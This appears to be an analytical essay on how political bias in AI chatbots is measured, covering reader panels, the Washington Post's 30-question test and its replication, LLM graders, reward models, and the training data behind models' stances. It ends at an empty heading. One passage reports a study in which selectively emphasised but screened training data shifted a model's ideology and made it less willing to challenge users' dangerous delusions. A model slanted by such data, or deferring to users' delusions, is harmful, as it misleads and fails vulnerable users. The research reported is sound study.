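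Changing tone alone may do little to reduce the bias people see. In the first study in *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), language models replaced loaded words in news text, but this had no significant effect on how biased, trustworthy or comprehensive readers found it. The researchers suggest that swapping words can't overcome people's defensiveness towards outlets on the other side. Readers in the chatbot study had no brand name to react to, so a neutral instruction might work less well in an app whose maker the user already distrusts.

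OpenAI responded to the 2025 study by saying that users can customise ChatGPT and that its Model Spec already calls for objectivity. A spokesperson told Fox Business that ChatGPT's purpose is to help people learn and explore ideas, "not to push particular viewpoints". Westwood, Grimmer and Hall answered that they had measured how the default answers look to users and had not assessed the companies' motives. OpenAI's account of its intentions and the readers' judgement of the answers can therefore both be true. The three also warned that customisation could produce echo chambers, especially if a model learns to give people whatever they "like". Customisation is also a poor defence of the default answers, since many users will never change the settings.

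### The hostile media effect

A 1985 study of television news casts doubt on any measure of bias based on readers' opinions. The psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same American news coverage of the 1982 massacre in Beirut's refugee camps, and each group thought it was biased against its own side. If this "hostile media effect" applies to chatbots, a perfectly balanced answer will look left-wing to Republicans and right-wing to Democrats, and a model's score will depend on how many of each the tester recruits.

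Some simple algebra shows how much the effect could explain. Let s be the slant that a reader with no stake in the issue would see, with negative numbers meaning a slant towards Democrats, and let h be the strength of the hostile media effect. Then

Republicans see s − h

Democrats see s + h.

If the answer is balanced, s is zero and the two groups see slants in opposite directions. If s is −0.15 and h is 0.10, Republicans see −0.25 and Democrats see −0.05, so both groups see a slant to the left, and Republicans see a larger one. The 2025 study found this second pattern for most companies. Partisan suspicion can explain the gap between the groups, but it can't easily explain why Democrats see a slant in their own favour, because suspicion would push their judgements towards seeing a slant to the right.

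Hall makes much the same reply in *AI's Political Architecture*, using a later round of the study on models released by late summer 2025. Readers again rated all the major models except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, with Musk's Grok now furthest left. Democrats alone saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models, and Hall concludes that partisanship doesn't entirely drive the perceptions. The reply is strong for those three models, but the result for the other two still depends on which readers the tester asks.

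The size of the slant is harder to measure than its direction. In the example above, averaging the two groups' ratings gives the right value of −0.15, but only because the effect was equally strong in both groups. Suppose that Republicans, having heard their leaders call AI "woke", are much more suspicious than Democrats. If the true slant s is only −0.05, and the effect is 0.20 for Republicans and zero for Democrats, Republicans again see −0.25 and Democrats −0.05. The survey results are the same, although the true slant is a third as large. A cautious tester could report the Democrats' figure alone, since the hostile media effect can only make it understate the slant.

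That would fail if Democrats also expect AI to lean left and read the answers with that in mind. Removing the models' names doesn't prevent this, because readers still know that a machine wrote the text. A tester could check by telling some readers that a person wrote the same answers. If those readers saw less slant, part of the perceived slant would come from AI's reputation.

A reader who sees a slant may not object to it. A Democrat may recognise the party's usual argument against the death penalty, mark the answer as favouring Democrats, and see nothing wrong with it. Hall's data suggest that people mostly do mind. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave much higher quality ratings to answers that readers scored as unslanted, although each party rated answers slanted its own way higher than the others did. But people may call an answer "unslanted" because they like it, so the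 ratings don't prove that balance made the answers seem better. The experiment with the neutral instruction is better evidence because the researchers changed the prompt themselves.

### One reporter and thirty words

In June 2026 the Washington Post put the same 30 questions to six newer models. A reporter, rather than a panel of readers, coded each answer as giving only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both. The Post also told the models to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade level, to avoid the first person and not to give "the essay" a title.

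OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The left-only share was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers. Each model answered 30 questions, so one answer changes a model's share by 3.3 percentage points, and Claude and Grok differ by one answer.

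The most surprising result came from Arya, a model that the right-wing platform Gab says it built with "Christian values and conservative principles". Half of Arya's 30 answers gave only left-leaning arguments. The Decoder adds that Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones, but the two figures don't fit together, because 15 is not twelve times any whole number. A difference of twelve answers, 15 against three, would fit. Either way, a company's description of its model is poor evidence of how the model will answer.

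Among the models in both tests, the Post and the 2025 readers agree that OpenAI's lean furthest left and Google's lean left the least. They disagree about DeepSeek, which the readers had judged close to neutral. A newer version of the model, the word limit, or the change from readers to a reporter could each explain the difference.

Vivek (2026) reported the Post's results under the headline *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*. The test recorded which arguments appeared in the answers, and no voters took part. Gemini is also an odd choice for the headline because it was the most balanced of the six.

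OpenAI had said in October 2025 that its models stay "near-objective" on neutral or slightly slanted prompts. The Post's questions are mostly plain, so a left-only share of 80% seems to contradict this. The results differ partly because OpenAI and the Post define bias differently. OpenAI averages the severity of several faults, while the Post counts answers that omit one side. The Post's instructions to the models also had a large effect.

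### What happens without the word limit

An independent analyst repeated the Post's test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, removed the test's features one at a time, and published the code and data. The table shows the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Repeated with the Post's instructions | Similar | 38.0% |
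| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without the whole system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without questions on fringe positions | 15.8% | 0% |

The word limit is the easiest of these choices to criticise, because few people ask a chatbot to deal with abortion in 30 words, and a model with so little room has to leave things out. But the limit makes answers from different models comparable and shows which argument a model puts first. It also leaves room for both sides. On the death penalty, "Supporters say it deters murder; opponents say it kills innocent people" takes eleven words, and Gemini gave both sides in 28 of its 30 answers under the same limit. So the limit seems to expose a difference between models that longer answers would partly conceal. The Post's figures describe very short answers reasonably well but are a poor guide to what people usually get.

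Removing the rest of the system prompt had an even larger effect on GPT-5.5, lowering the left-only share by another 28 points, even though nothing in that text mentions politics. When the analyst removed sentences individually, the ban on titles seemed to matter more than the ninth-grade reading level. The likely cause was the word "essay" in the ban, which may lead a model to argue for one side, as school essays often do. Versions of the ban without that word seemed to confirm this. However, all these differences were within the margin of error, so the explanation is a plausible guess.

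Removing the system prompt doesn't quite reproduce what people see in the apps either, since those have system prompts of their own.

### Which questions count

Removing the instructions changed what the models wrote, whereas dropping questions, as in the last row of the table, changed only which answers the analyst counted.

The rule was to keep a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favour the answer coded as left and at least 30% of Republicans favour the answer coded as right. One of the questions it removed was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. The Post's coding treats "yes" as the right-leaning answer, but most Republicans would say no, so a model's opposition to conquest does little to show a bias against them. Gemini was the only one of the six models to offer an argument for expansion, which was that it could help the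 American economy. The Post's coding counts this in Gemini's favour, which some people would dispute.

The percentages imply that the analyst collected five answers to each question, or 150 per model, and that the rule kept 95 of those 150, covering 19 questions. By that count, GPT-5.5 gave 51 left-only answers to the full set without a system prompt, and the analyst kept 15 of them. The other 36 made up 65% of the 55 GPT-5.5 answers that the analyst dropped. The analyst also dropped all 14 of Claude's left-only answers.

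The rule has a big effect, and it deserves more scrutiny than the word limit because it removed 11 of the 30 questions and the analyst chose it after the Post had published its results. The 30% cut-off is also arbitrary. A view held by a quarter of Republicans still belongs to millions of people, some of whom would want a chatbot to explain it fairly. Reporting the results at 20%, 30% and 40% would show how much the cut-off matters. Dropping the conquest question seems right to me only in a test of partisan lean, because it would be one of the best questions on the list for testing whether models explain unpopular views.

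The analyst also writes that instructions with no political content can move GPT-5.5 from 15.8% to 80.0%. This overstates their effect, because the lower figure leaves out 11 questions. With all 30 questions included, the instructions move GPT-5.5 from 34% to 80%. That change is still larger than the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude in the Post's original test.

Claude's score of zero should also be treated with some caution, because it rests on only 19 questions. If Claude gave one-sided answers to a tenth of all such questions, it would still score zero on about one in seven samples of 19.

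A panel of readers works better than a coding table for fringe questions. The Post had to decide in advance which answer to the conquest question was right-wing. With a panel, nobody has to decide whether the question is fringe, and Republican readers who reject conquest would probably not mark an answer as slanted for rejecting it too.

### Four verdicts on the same answers

Counting which sides appear in an answer can miss which side the answer favors. A model can give the arguments for and against single-payer health care, in which the government insures everyone, and then recommend it. The Post's coding labels such an answer "both". The analyst therefore had the remaining 95 answers per model scored again by stricter criteria.

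| Share of answers that… | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Give only left-leaning arguments | 15.8% | 0% |
| Fail to present right-leaning arguments substantively | 21.1% | 0% |
| Are left of centre overall | 67.4% | 15.8% |
| Show any preference for the left | 72.6% | 29.5% |

The models, prompts and questions are the same in every row. GPT-5.5 usually presents conservative arguments and then leans at least slightly the other way. Someone who wants to hear both sides will therefore find most of its answers acceptable, while someone who wants a chatbot to show no preference will object to nearly three quarters of them.

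The strictest criterion, which counts any preference, gives GPT-5.5 a figure of 72.6%, close to the Post's 80%. But the Post counted answers that left out one side altogether, while the 72.6% includes answers that treat both sides seriously and lean slightly left. Only 10.5% of GPT-5.5's answers were solidly left-wing. Counting any preference sets a very low threshold for bias, and most human columnists would also meet it.

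Loaded questions can also inflate that figure. One of the Post's questions asks whether the government should decide what colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail?" Many conservatives support academic freedom and would dislike the implication that they don't. An answer in favour of it could count as a preference for the left even if a centrist wrote it. Partly for this reason, the analyst added a measure of overall leaning based on evidence, framing, concessions and recommendations. On this measure, Claude's figure falls from 29.5% to 15.8%, but GPT-5.5's falls only from 72.6% to 67.4%. Loaded wording therefore doesn't seem to explain most of GPT-5.5's lean.

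### Models as judges of other models

Two language models did the scoring, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Both come from companies whose models were being tested. Hall objects to this kind of arrangement, arguing that a model may not detect a bias it shares and that the public won't trust companies to evaluate their own models. In the 2025 study, models could write more neutral answers when told to, but could not judge slant as human readers did. Those models are now old, but in the 2026 experiment on news text, readers simulated by a language model still reacted strongly to wording changes that real readers did not react to.

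The analyst ran several checks. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same label as the Post on 178 of its 180 answers, which also suggests that the Post's coding was consistent enough for someone else to reproduce. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 94% of Claude Fable 5's verdicts, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with 85% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Most of the disagreements concerned answers written without the word limit, where Claude sometimes counted a brief, sceptical mention of a conservative idea as giving both sides. The analyst reviewed 20 of the disputed cases and sided with GPT-5.6 Sol in 19. The analyst also labelled 30 more answers without seeing GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, and agreed with it on all of them.

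These checks make the first table fairly trustworthy. Deciding whether a text contains arguments from both sides is mostly a reading task, and people and models gave similar answers. The agreement on the Post's labels is much weaker evidence for the scores on the stricter criteria, because it came from answers of 30 words or fewer and from a simpler question. A grader needs an idea of where the centre is to call an answer "left of centre", and two models with a similar lean could agree on the wrong place. If the graders lean left, they would tend to see left-leaning answers as balanced, so the 67.4% could be too low. The analyst, who was arguing that the Post had exaggerated, did the human check on these scores by reviewing a random subset.

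The results at least show no obvious bias toward the companies that made the graders, since they are unflattering to OpenAI, which made one of the graders. The better remedy is to show the answers to Republicans and Democrats, with the models' names removed, and ask which way each answer leans. Hall told Harrison that surveys on the scale of the 2025 study cost too much to run regularly. This one would be smaller, requiring about 2,600 people to judge 190 answers, with 250 judgements per answer and 18 per person.

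## When factual accuracy and political balance conflict

A panel of readers could agree that an answer about climate change leans left, and the answer could still be correct. People want chatbots to be both accurate and politically balanced, and a United States government rule for the models that agencies buy demands both. According to a common argument, no model can manage this on every question:

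1. A neutral model treats the two sides of a political dispute alike.
2. Some political disputes are partly about facts.
3. On some of these facts, the evidence clearly favours one side.
4. An accurate model follows the evidence, so it treats the two sides differently on those facts.
5. Therefore no model can be both accurate and neutral on every question.

The argument depends on what "alike" means. The conclusion follows if a neutral model must give both sides' claims equal credence, but not if it only has to hold them to the same standard of evidence, because one standard can produce unequal results. A referee who calls ten fouls on one team and two on the other may have applied the same rules to both. But most tests of bias measure results. The Washington Post's coding, for example, takes no account of whether the side an answer leaves out had any evidence. So the conflict is real for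 those tests, even if it doesn't arise under one ideal of neutrality.

### Facts that help each side

Human-caused climate change is the usual example. Fossil fuels and industry produced 91% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 2020, according to Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*, and greenhouse gases are the main driver of warming. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to doubt that warming is human-caused, so an accurate answer will sound Democratic to many Americans.

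The same page has figures that support the other side. A town of 150,000 people in the European Union uses about one terawatt-hour of electricity a year. If all of it came from coal, about 25 people would die prematurely each year, mostly from air pollution. Gas would cause three deaths a year, and nuclear power one every 33 years. The nuclear figure is based on a Chernobyl death toll of 433, which many critics of nuclear power would call far too low. Even if the true toll were ten times higher, the rate would be about one death every 15 years.

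Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* reports that 69% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats favoured more nuclear plants in 2025. Among opponents, 44% gave safety as their main reason. An accurate answer about safety therefore undercuts the most common objection to a policy that more Republicans than Democrats support. But someone can accept nuclear power's low death rate and still oppose new plants because of the cost or the waste.

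People also cite genetically modified food as an example against the left, although opposition to it in the United States isn't clearly partisan. The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops then on sale posed a different risk to human health from conventionally bred ones, but acknowledged that subtle or long-term effects are hard to detect. A model that reports this accurately will annoy some users, but its position on a left-right scale won't change much.

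These examples show that either party can make the argument, but they don't offset each other equally. In Pew's survey, the parties were 17 points apart on nuclear power and 50 points apart on coal mining. By 2026, Gallup found a gap of only 10 points on whether to put more emphasis on nuclear power, the narrowest for any energy source in its survey. A correct answer about reactor safety may soon not be associated with either party. An accurate model's overall political lean therefore depends on which factual questions the tester includes, and nobody has a complete list of politically awkward facts from which to draw a fair sample.

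### False balance

A model could avoid the conflict by giving both sides equal weight regardless of the evidence. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) calls this false balance, which it defines as presenting opposing views as equally credible despite clear consensus or evidence for one of them. One of its examples is a commentator who accepts that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii but thinks it's fine for others to keep questioning it. False balance often starts from the journalistic habit of letting the audience decide, which works for opinions but not for facts that anyone can check.

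At least some models don't shift towards false balance when users express scepticism about science. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three open models, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and found that none did. Llama's use of language asserting the scientific consensus instead rose from 0.066 to 0.185 on the researchers' measure. This is good for accuracy, but it also means that Llama gave sceptics a more insistent answer about the same facts, which they might reasonably find patronising even if every sentence were true.

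### Confining neutrality to values

The usual way to repair the argument is to require accuracy on questions of fact and neutrality only on questions of value. A model would then say plainly that human activity has warmed the climate, but present several views on whether to tax carbon. The definition of neutrality in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* follows this approach. It requires that encyclopedia articles not exaggerate fringe views or state "seriously contested assertions" as facts.

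Someone still has to decide what counts as seriously contested. If public disagreement is enough, an American model would have to hedge about the cause of global warming. Counting only disagreement among experts means choosing the experts. Choosing them is fairly easy for the safety of crops and harder for the effects of a minimum wage, on which economists disagree.

Many political claims also combine a fact with a value. "Nuclear power is safe" contains a claim about death rates, but also a judgement about how much risk is acceptable and whether a rare disaster is worse than steady deaths from air pollution. A model can separate the two by giving the death rates and explaining why people weigh disasters differently. This works less well for words like "racist" or "extremist", because people disagree about which facts would make the word apply.

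Neutrality on values has limits too. Ceron and colleagues decline to call for an equal balance of opinions in training data, because giving every opinion the same opportunity could mean including defenses of Nazism. Fisher and colleagues would include only "reasonable" views, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls, but they point out that he deliberately left the word vague.

Separating facts from values also doesn't prevent a model from slanting an answer through its choice of facts. Suppose two models are asked about nuclear power. One answer lists the mass evacuations forced by Chernobyl and Fukushima, the frequent budget overruns on new reactors, and the thousands of years that the waste stays radioactive. The other lists nuclear power's very low carbon emissions, its ability to run when the wind drops, and a death rate 99.8% lower than coal's for the same amount of electricity.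 Both answers would pass a fact-check, although both are slanted.

Training a model on selected facts can also slant it. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. The answers came in right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced versions, all in dry academic prose that named no parties or politicians. Training on the right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on most other subjects, including criminal justice and the environment, and the left-leaning answers moved it to the left. Graham and colleagues had checked that every answer was factually defensible, and the data passed OpenAI's screening.

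"Factually defensible" is a weaker standard than "true", since economists can defend many claims that other economists reject. Another of their datasets is closer to a pure test of selective emphasis. It contained 50 pieces of sales advice for food supplements, which emphasised whatever helped to sell the product. Every claim had research support, so a developer who checked each example for accuracy would have found nothing wrong. After training on it, the model was less willing to challenge users who expressed dangerous delusions, and its score for doing so fell from 0.74 to 0.59.

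### Training models to prefer true statements

If accuracy pushes models to the left, training a model to prefer true statements should produce a left lean even without political training data. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested this on reward models, which score answers during post-training. The experiment is old and used small models, but people still cite it as evidence that truth has a political lean.

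The team started with three sizes of Pythia, an open base model, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numerical settings). They trained each size on four collections of true and false statements, making twelve combinations:

- TruthfulQA, which contains questions designed to draw out false answers.
- FEVER, which contains facts about people, places and other subjects from Wikipedia.
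- SciQ, which contains science questions.
- A set of 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods that the team generated with GPT-4 and Gemini.

They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements got higher scores on average, and the gap was usually wider in larger models. The combinations aren't independent, because they share one family of base models and one set of political statements. If they were independent, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided about three times in a thousand.

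Fulay and colleagues also tested three reward models that other developers had trained on human preferences, and these leaned left too. Each number in the table is the overall effect of a statement's political side plus the topic's coefficient in their regression. A negative number means that left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so numbers can be compared only within a column.

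| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Healthcare | −0.54 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

In the second column, the models trained on true statements lean left most on labour unions, more than three times as much as on climate change. If they leaned left because they had learned established facts, the lean should be largest on climate change. Whether unions deserve support is mostly a question of values and disputed economics, which science questions can't settle. The same models preferred the conservative side on the death penalty. In the other column, the lean is largest on climate change, but those models learned from people's preferences rather than from facts.

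Fulay and colleagues looked for other explanations. Political content in the training data could have caused the lean, but they found it in only about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other collections, and removed it before training. Style could also have caused it. If false statements and conservative statements both contained more words like "not", a model could learn to score both lower. To check, the team trained a much simpler model that used only sequences of up to three words. It reproduced the lean for the generated facts but not for the other three collections.

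The political statements may be part of the problem. On clean energy, GPT-3.5 wrote a left-leaning statement that it will bring jobs and a sustainable future, and a right-leaning one that subsidies distort the market and waste taxpayers' money. A reward model that slightly favors positive sentences would score the first one higher. The pairs also may not have been equally clear examples of their sides, because a small language model used to check them gave the left-leaning statements an average probability of 81% of being liberal, and the right-leaning ones an average probability of 65% of being conservative.

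Fine-tuning may also cause some of the shift, since Kamal and colleagues found that training on neutral text moves scores on the Political Compass as often as training on political text does. One control would be to train the same Pythia models to prefer false statements. If they leaned right, training for truth would seem to be the cause. If they still leaned left, the cause would probably be Pythia's pretraining or the political statements. Fulay and colleagues leave open whether training for truth produces more or less bias than training for something else.

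No published study seems to have repeated the experiment directly. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models agree more with left-leaning parties on a German voting questionnaire, which fits the experiment's result about size. However, Kamal and colleagues note that earlier work on the Political Compass found no such effect. The experiment therefore shows a left lean of unknown cause in small reward models and is poor evidence that the truth leans left.

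### Is a left lean inevitable?

In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, the philosopher Thilo Hagendorff argues more broadly that because developers train models to be harmless and honest, the models must lean left. In his view, harmlessness involves values such as fairness and inclusion, which belong mainly to the left, and honesty means following expert consensus, which the right rejects more often. He concludes that researchers who call the lean a problem are in effect arguing against making models safe.

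The premise about harmlessness has some support. In *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to rank five moral foundations, and all seven put care first and fairness second, ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. But Neuman and colleagues explain that conservatives also fully accept care and fairness, and differ in giving more weight to the other three. Someone who opposes abortion because it kills a child is making an argument about harm, and someone who opposes racial preferences in university admissions is usually making one about fairness. Avoiding harm therefore leads to left-leaning positions only after someone has decided whose harms count and how much.

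Hagendorff also cites studies that link left-leaning governments to lower inequality, less military spending and longer lives. These are mostly correlations. US states with Democratic governments tend to be richer, for example, and richer people live longer whoever governs them. Even if left-wing policies did reduce harm, a model wouldn't have to endorse them to be harmless. It can refuse to help someone build a bomb or write threats without having a view on the top tax rate.

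An honest model will contradict people who deny climate change or the effectiveness of vaccines, and such people are more common on the far right, as the premise about honesty holds. But it will also contradict people who think nuclear power is deadlier than coal. Hagendorff cites Fulay and colleagues' experiment as support for the premise and suggests that the models probably leaned left because they acknowledged the science on climate and public health. The experiment's results by topic fit this explanation badly, since the lean was small on climate and absent on healthcare.

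Hagendorff concedes that companies could have chosen other values. A conservative developer might add loyalty, patriotism and respect for tradition, which Hagendorff says are missing from current alignment guidelines. A conservative user might want these even if they made a model less harmless "in the liberal sense". The values companies chose help to explain why today's models lean left, but the fact that they had a choice undermines the claim that models must lean left. If harmlessness has a liberal sense, it presumably has others, and a company could train for one of those.

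The argument also assumes that the lean comes from post-training. In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. Across ten models and 37 languages, texts from far-right and nationalist parties had higher perplexity than texts from social democrats, and the pattern was much the same before and after post-training. This doesn't refute Hagendorff, because perplexity doesn't measure whether a model agrees with a text, but it suggests that training for harmlessness may not be the only cause of the lean.

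A single harmless and honest model without a left lean would disprove the claim that such a lean is inevitable. The right-leaning models that Graham and colleagues trained are bad candidates. One of them attributed most of the gap in IQ scores between Black and White Americans to genetic differences, so Hagendorff could reply that it was no longer harmless or honest. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash is a better candidate. Neuman and colleagues found no measurable lean in it across a dozen scales of political ideology, and they report that using the scales' midpoints as the standard would hardly change the results. Barmettler also found that models on the left of a Swiss questionnaire voted closer to the centre on real referenda. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well to the left on the Political Compass, so a defender of the argument can always point to a different test.

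A weaker version of Hagendorff's claim is plausible. Given how the main companies currently define harm, a mild left lean by American standards is a predictable result of training. But the companies chose those definitions, and people can defend or criticise that choice.

### Ruling out a factual explanation

Social media companies faced a similar dispute over suspending conservative users. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) reports on 9,000 Twitter users who had posted election hashtags in October 2020. By the following July, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of those who had shared a Trump hashtag and 4.5% of those who had shared a Biden one. But the Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites, whether the sites were rated by professional fact-checkers or by politically balanced groups of ordinary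 people. The researchers concluded that the unequal suspensions could not establish whether Twitter was biased.

Tests of language models need the same correction. With a term for the evidence, the earlier condition for unequal help with two opposing requests becomes

|q(x) − q(x′) − e| > t,

where e is the difference that the facts justify. On a pure question of value, e is zero and any large difference counts. Suppose a model rates 40% of a sample of Republican posts as false, and 20% of Democratic ones. If politically balanced fact-checkers who can't see the authors' names rate 35% and 20% as false, then e is 15 points, and only 5 of the 20 points need another explanation. The correction works against companies too. A company that says "the facts lean that way" has to show which facts, and that they account for the whole difference.

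Estimating e can be difficult. *@Grok Is This True?* analyses about 1.7 million requests to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity to check posts on X. Both rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, as professional fact-checkers had in earlier studies. Elon Musk opposes "woke" AI, so a shared company ideology seems an unlikely explanation. But the chatbots agreed on only 52.6% of the posts they both rated, and human fact-checkers agreed with each other on only 64% of a sample of 100 posts. With ratings this inconsistent, a remaining gap of 5 points would be weak evidence of bias.

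Testers can avoid estimating e by using only claims that are equally false. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) describes a test in which models answered questions containing misinformation about German political parties. OpenAI's GPT rejected misinformation about the far-right AfD more strongly than misinformation about other parties, even on matters it knew little about, so better knowledge of the AfD doesn't seem to explain the difference. Where the model knew the facts, its highest rejection rates were 57% for the AfD and 52% for the far-left Die Linke, which looks more like caution about radical parties than a preference for the left. Equally false claims can still differ in plausibility, and a false claim about a party with extreme, well-known positions may be easier to spot. A tester would need to match the claims for difficulty as well as truth before attributing the difference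 to bias.

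## Whether an answer comes from pretraining, post-training or the prompt

If a model still leans to one side after a tester has allowed for the facts, people usually want to know what caused the lean, because some causes are much easier to fix than others. A company can edit a system prompt in a minute, but to change the text a model learned from in pretraining, the developer has to train the model again from scratch.

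"Where does the lean come from?" can mean three things:

- When does the lean first show? A tester can find out by giving the base model and the finished model the same test.
- What change would remove it? Someone has to make the change and test the model again.
- What could produce a lean like this? Someone has to take a model without the lean and create one, for example by training it on partisan text.

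An ideological lean can first show at a later stage of training than the one it came from. For example, it might appear after post-training only because the base model couldn't answer questions, even if the content of the answers came from pretraining.

The prompt is the easiest of the three causes to study, because a tester can change it without training anything. In the repeat of the Washington Post's test, instructions with no political content raised GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers from 34% to 80%. But that result doesn't explain why the extra one-sided answers were left-wing instead of right-wing, which must depend partly on how OpenAI trained the model.

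### A lean with two causes

Suppose a developer has two pretraining datasets, A and B, and two sets of post-training material, P and Q. It trains a model on each of the four combinations and measures how far each one leans.

| | Post-training P | Post-training Q |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus A | 0 | 0 |
| Corpus B | 0 | 10 |

The developer used to make its model from corpus A with post-training P, and now uses corpus B with post-training Q. To find out what caused the lean, it repeats the two changes one at a time. If it changes the corpus first, the lean stays at 0 and then jumps to 10 with the new post-training, so post-training seems to account for all of it. If it changes the post-training first, the lean appears only once the corpus changes too, so the corpus seems to account for all of it.

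Asking what would remove the lean doesn't show how much each cause contributed either. Going back to corpus A removes all 10 points, and so does going back to post-training P, so each cause would be responsible for 100%. The developer could average each cause's effect over the two orders, which gives each 5 points. This average is called the Shapley value, and economists use it to divide a joint venture's profits among the partners. It is a reasonable way to share out credit, but a developer who used it as a prediction would expect going back to corpus A to remove 5 points, when it would remove all 10.

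Percentages make sense when the effects add up. If corpus B added 4 points with either kind of post-training, and post-training Q added 6 with either corpus, the shares would be 40% and 60% whichever was changed first. Most researchers can't afford to build all four models, so they usually don't know whether the effects add up. Someone who says a lean is "mostly due to post-training" is assuming that they do.

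### Political content in the training data

In a 2026 revision of their study, Ceron and colleagues measured how much political text is in the training data of three open models. They took large samples from six datasets and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral in American terms.

| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left documents for each right one |
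|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | End of Olmo 3's pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | Example answers for Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
| DPO mix | Preference training of Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

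Political text was rarer in the post-training data than in the pretraining data, but more lopsided.

Labelling errors could have skewed the ratios in either direction. On a set of news articles already rated by people, the two models identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher. But the models' instructions listed "estate tax" as a left-leaning term and "death tax" as a right-leaning one. "Estate tax" is the tax's legal name, so the models might label a neutral article about inheritance law as left-leaning. This kind of error could hardly produce a ratio of six to one, though it might matter for a ratio of 1.66. A second check counted documents from known news outlets and also found more from left-leaning ones, but it covered only documents that the models had already labelled left or right.

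Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires. They asked about each statement 2,160 times in varying words, and combined the answers into stances on eight issues, such as expanded social welfare and restrictive migration policy. A stance of +1 means constant support and −1 constant opposition. For the training data, they used

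stance = (S − O) / (S + O),

where S and O are the numbers of documents that support and oppose the policy. Across seven pairings of a model with a dataset, the stances in the data and in the answers had an average correlation of 0.88. For Olmo 3's base model it was already 0.91 or 0.92, depending on the dataset. Pythia's was only 0.66, which is not statistically significant.

Even a correlation as high as 0.88 depends partly on how the issues are named. Suppose there are eight issues, four named after left-wing policies and four after right-wing ones, and both a corpus and a model lean left on all of them. On two issues in each group, the corpus's stance has a strength of 0.6 and the model's 0.8, and on the other two these strengths are swapped. The correlation is then 0.96, because both have positive scores on the left-wing policies and negative scores on the right-wing ones. If the four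 right-wing policies are renamed as their opposites, so that "restrictive migration" becomes "open migration", all the scores become positive and the correlation falls to −1, although no document or answer has changed.

The real results are surely less extreme than that. For example, the stance on law and order is weak in nearly all the datasets and models, and that match would remain after any renaming. But the high correlation may reflect little more than the data and the models leaning the same way on most of the eight issues.

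Correlation also doesn't measure how strong the stances are. If post-training made every stance in a base model five times as strong, the correlation with the data would stay the same. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the match is already there after pretraining, because the correlation rises only from 0.91 for Olmo 3's base model to 0.96 after training on the example answers. That conclusion is fair for the direction of the stances, but the correlations can't show how much post-training added to their strength.

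Finally, there was no right-leaning corpus for comparison. The stances in the four pretraining datasets correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably match a dataset it had never seen about as well as its own. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*. They asked eight models about 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights, and searched public datasets for documents about the same cases. Two versions of OLMo, an earlier model in the Olmo family, had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with Dolma, their training dataset. But GPT-4o also correlated significantly with Dolma. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4o's training data, though it probably included similar web pages. The finding is consistent with models picking up their politics from the web, but it can't connect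 a particular model with a particular dataset.

Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between models' answers and post-training data. They used Llama 3 70B, one of the eight models they were testing, to label the documents. If it misreads an argument about the death penalty, it might make the same mistake when labelling documents and when answering questions, which would inflate the correlation between its answers and the data.

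### What post-training did to seven models

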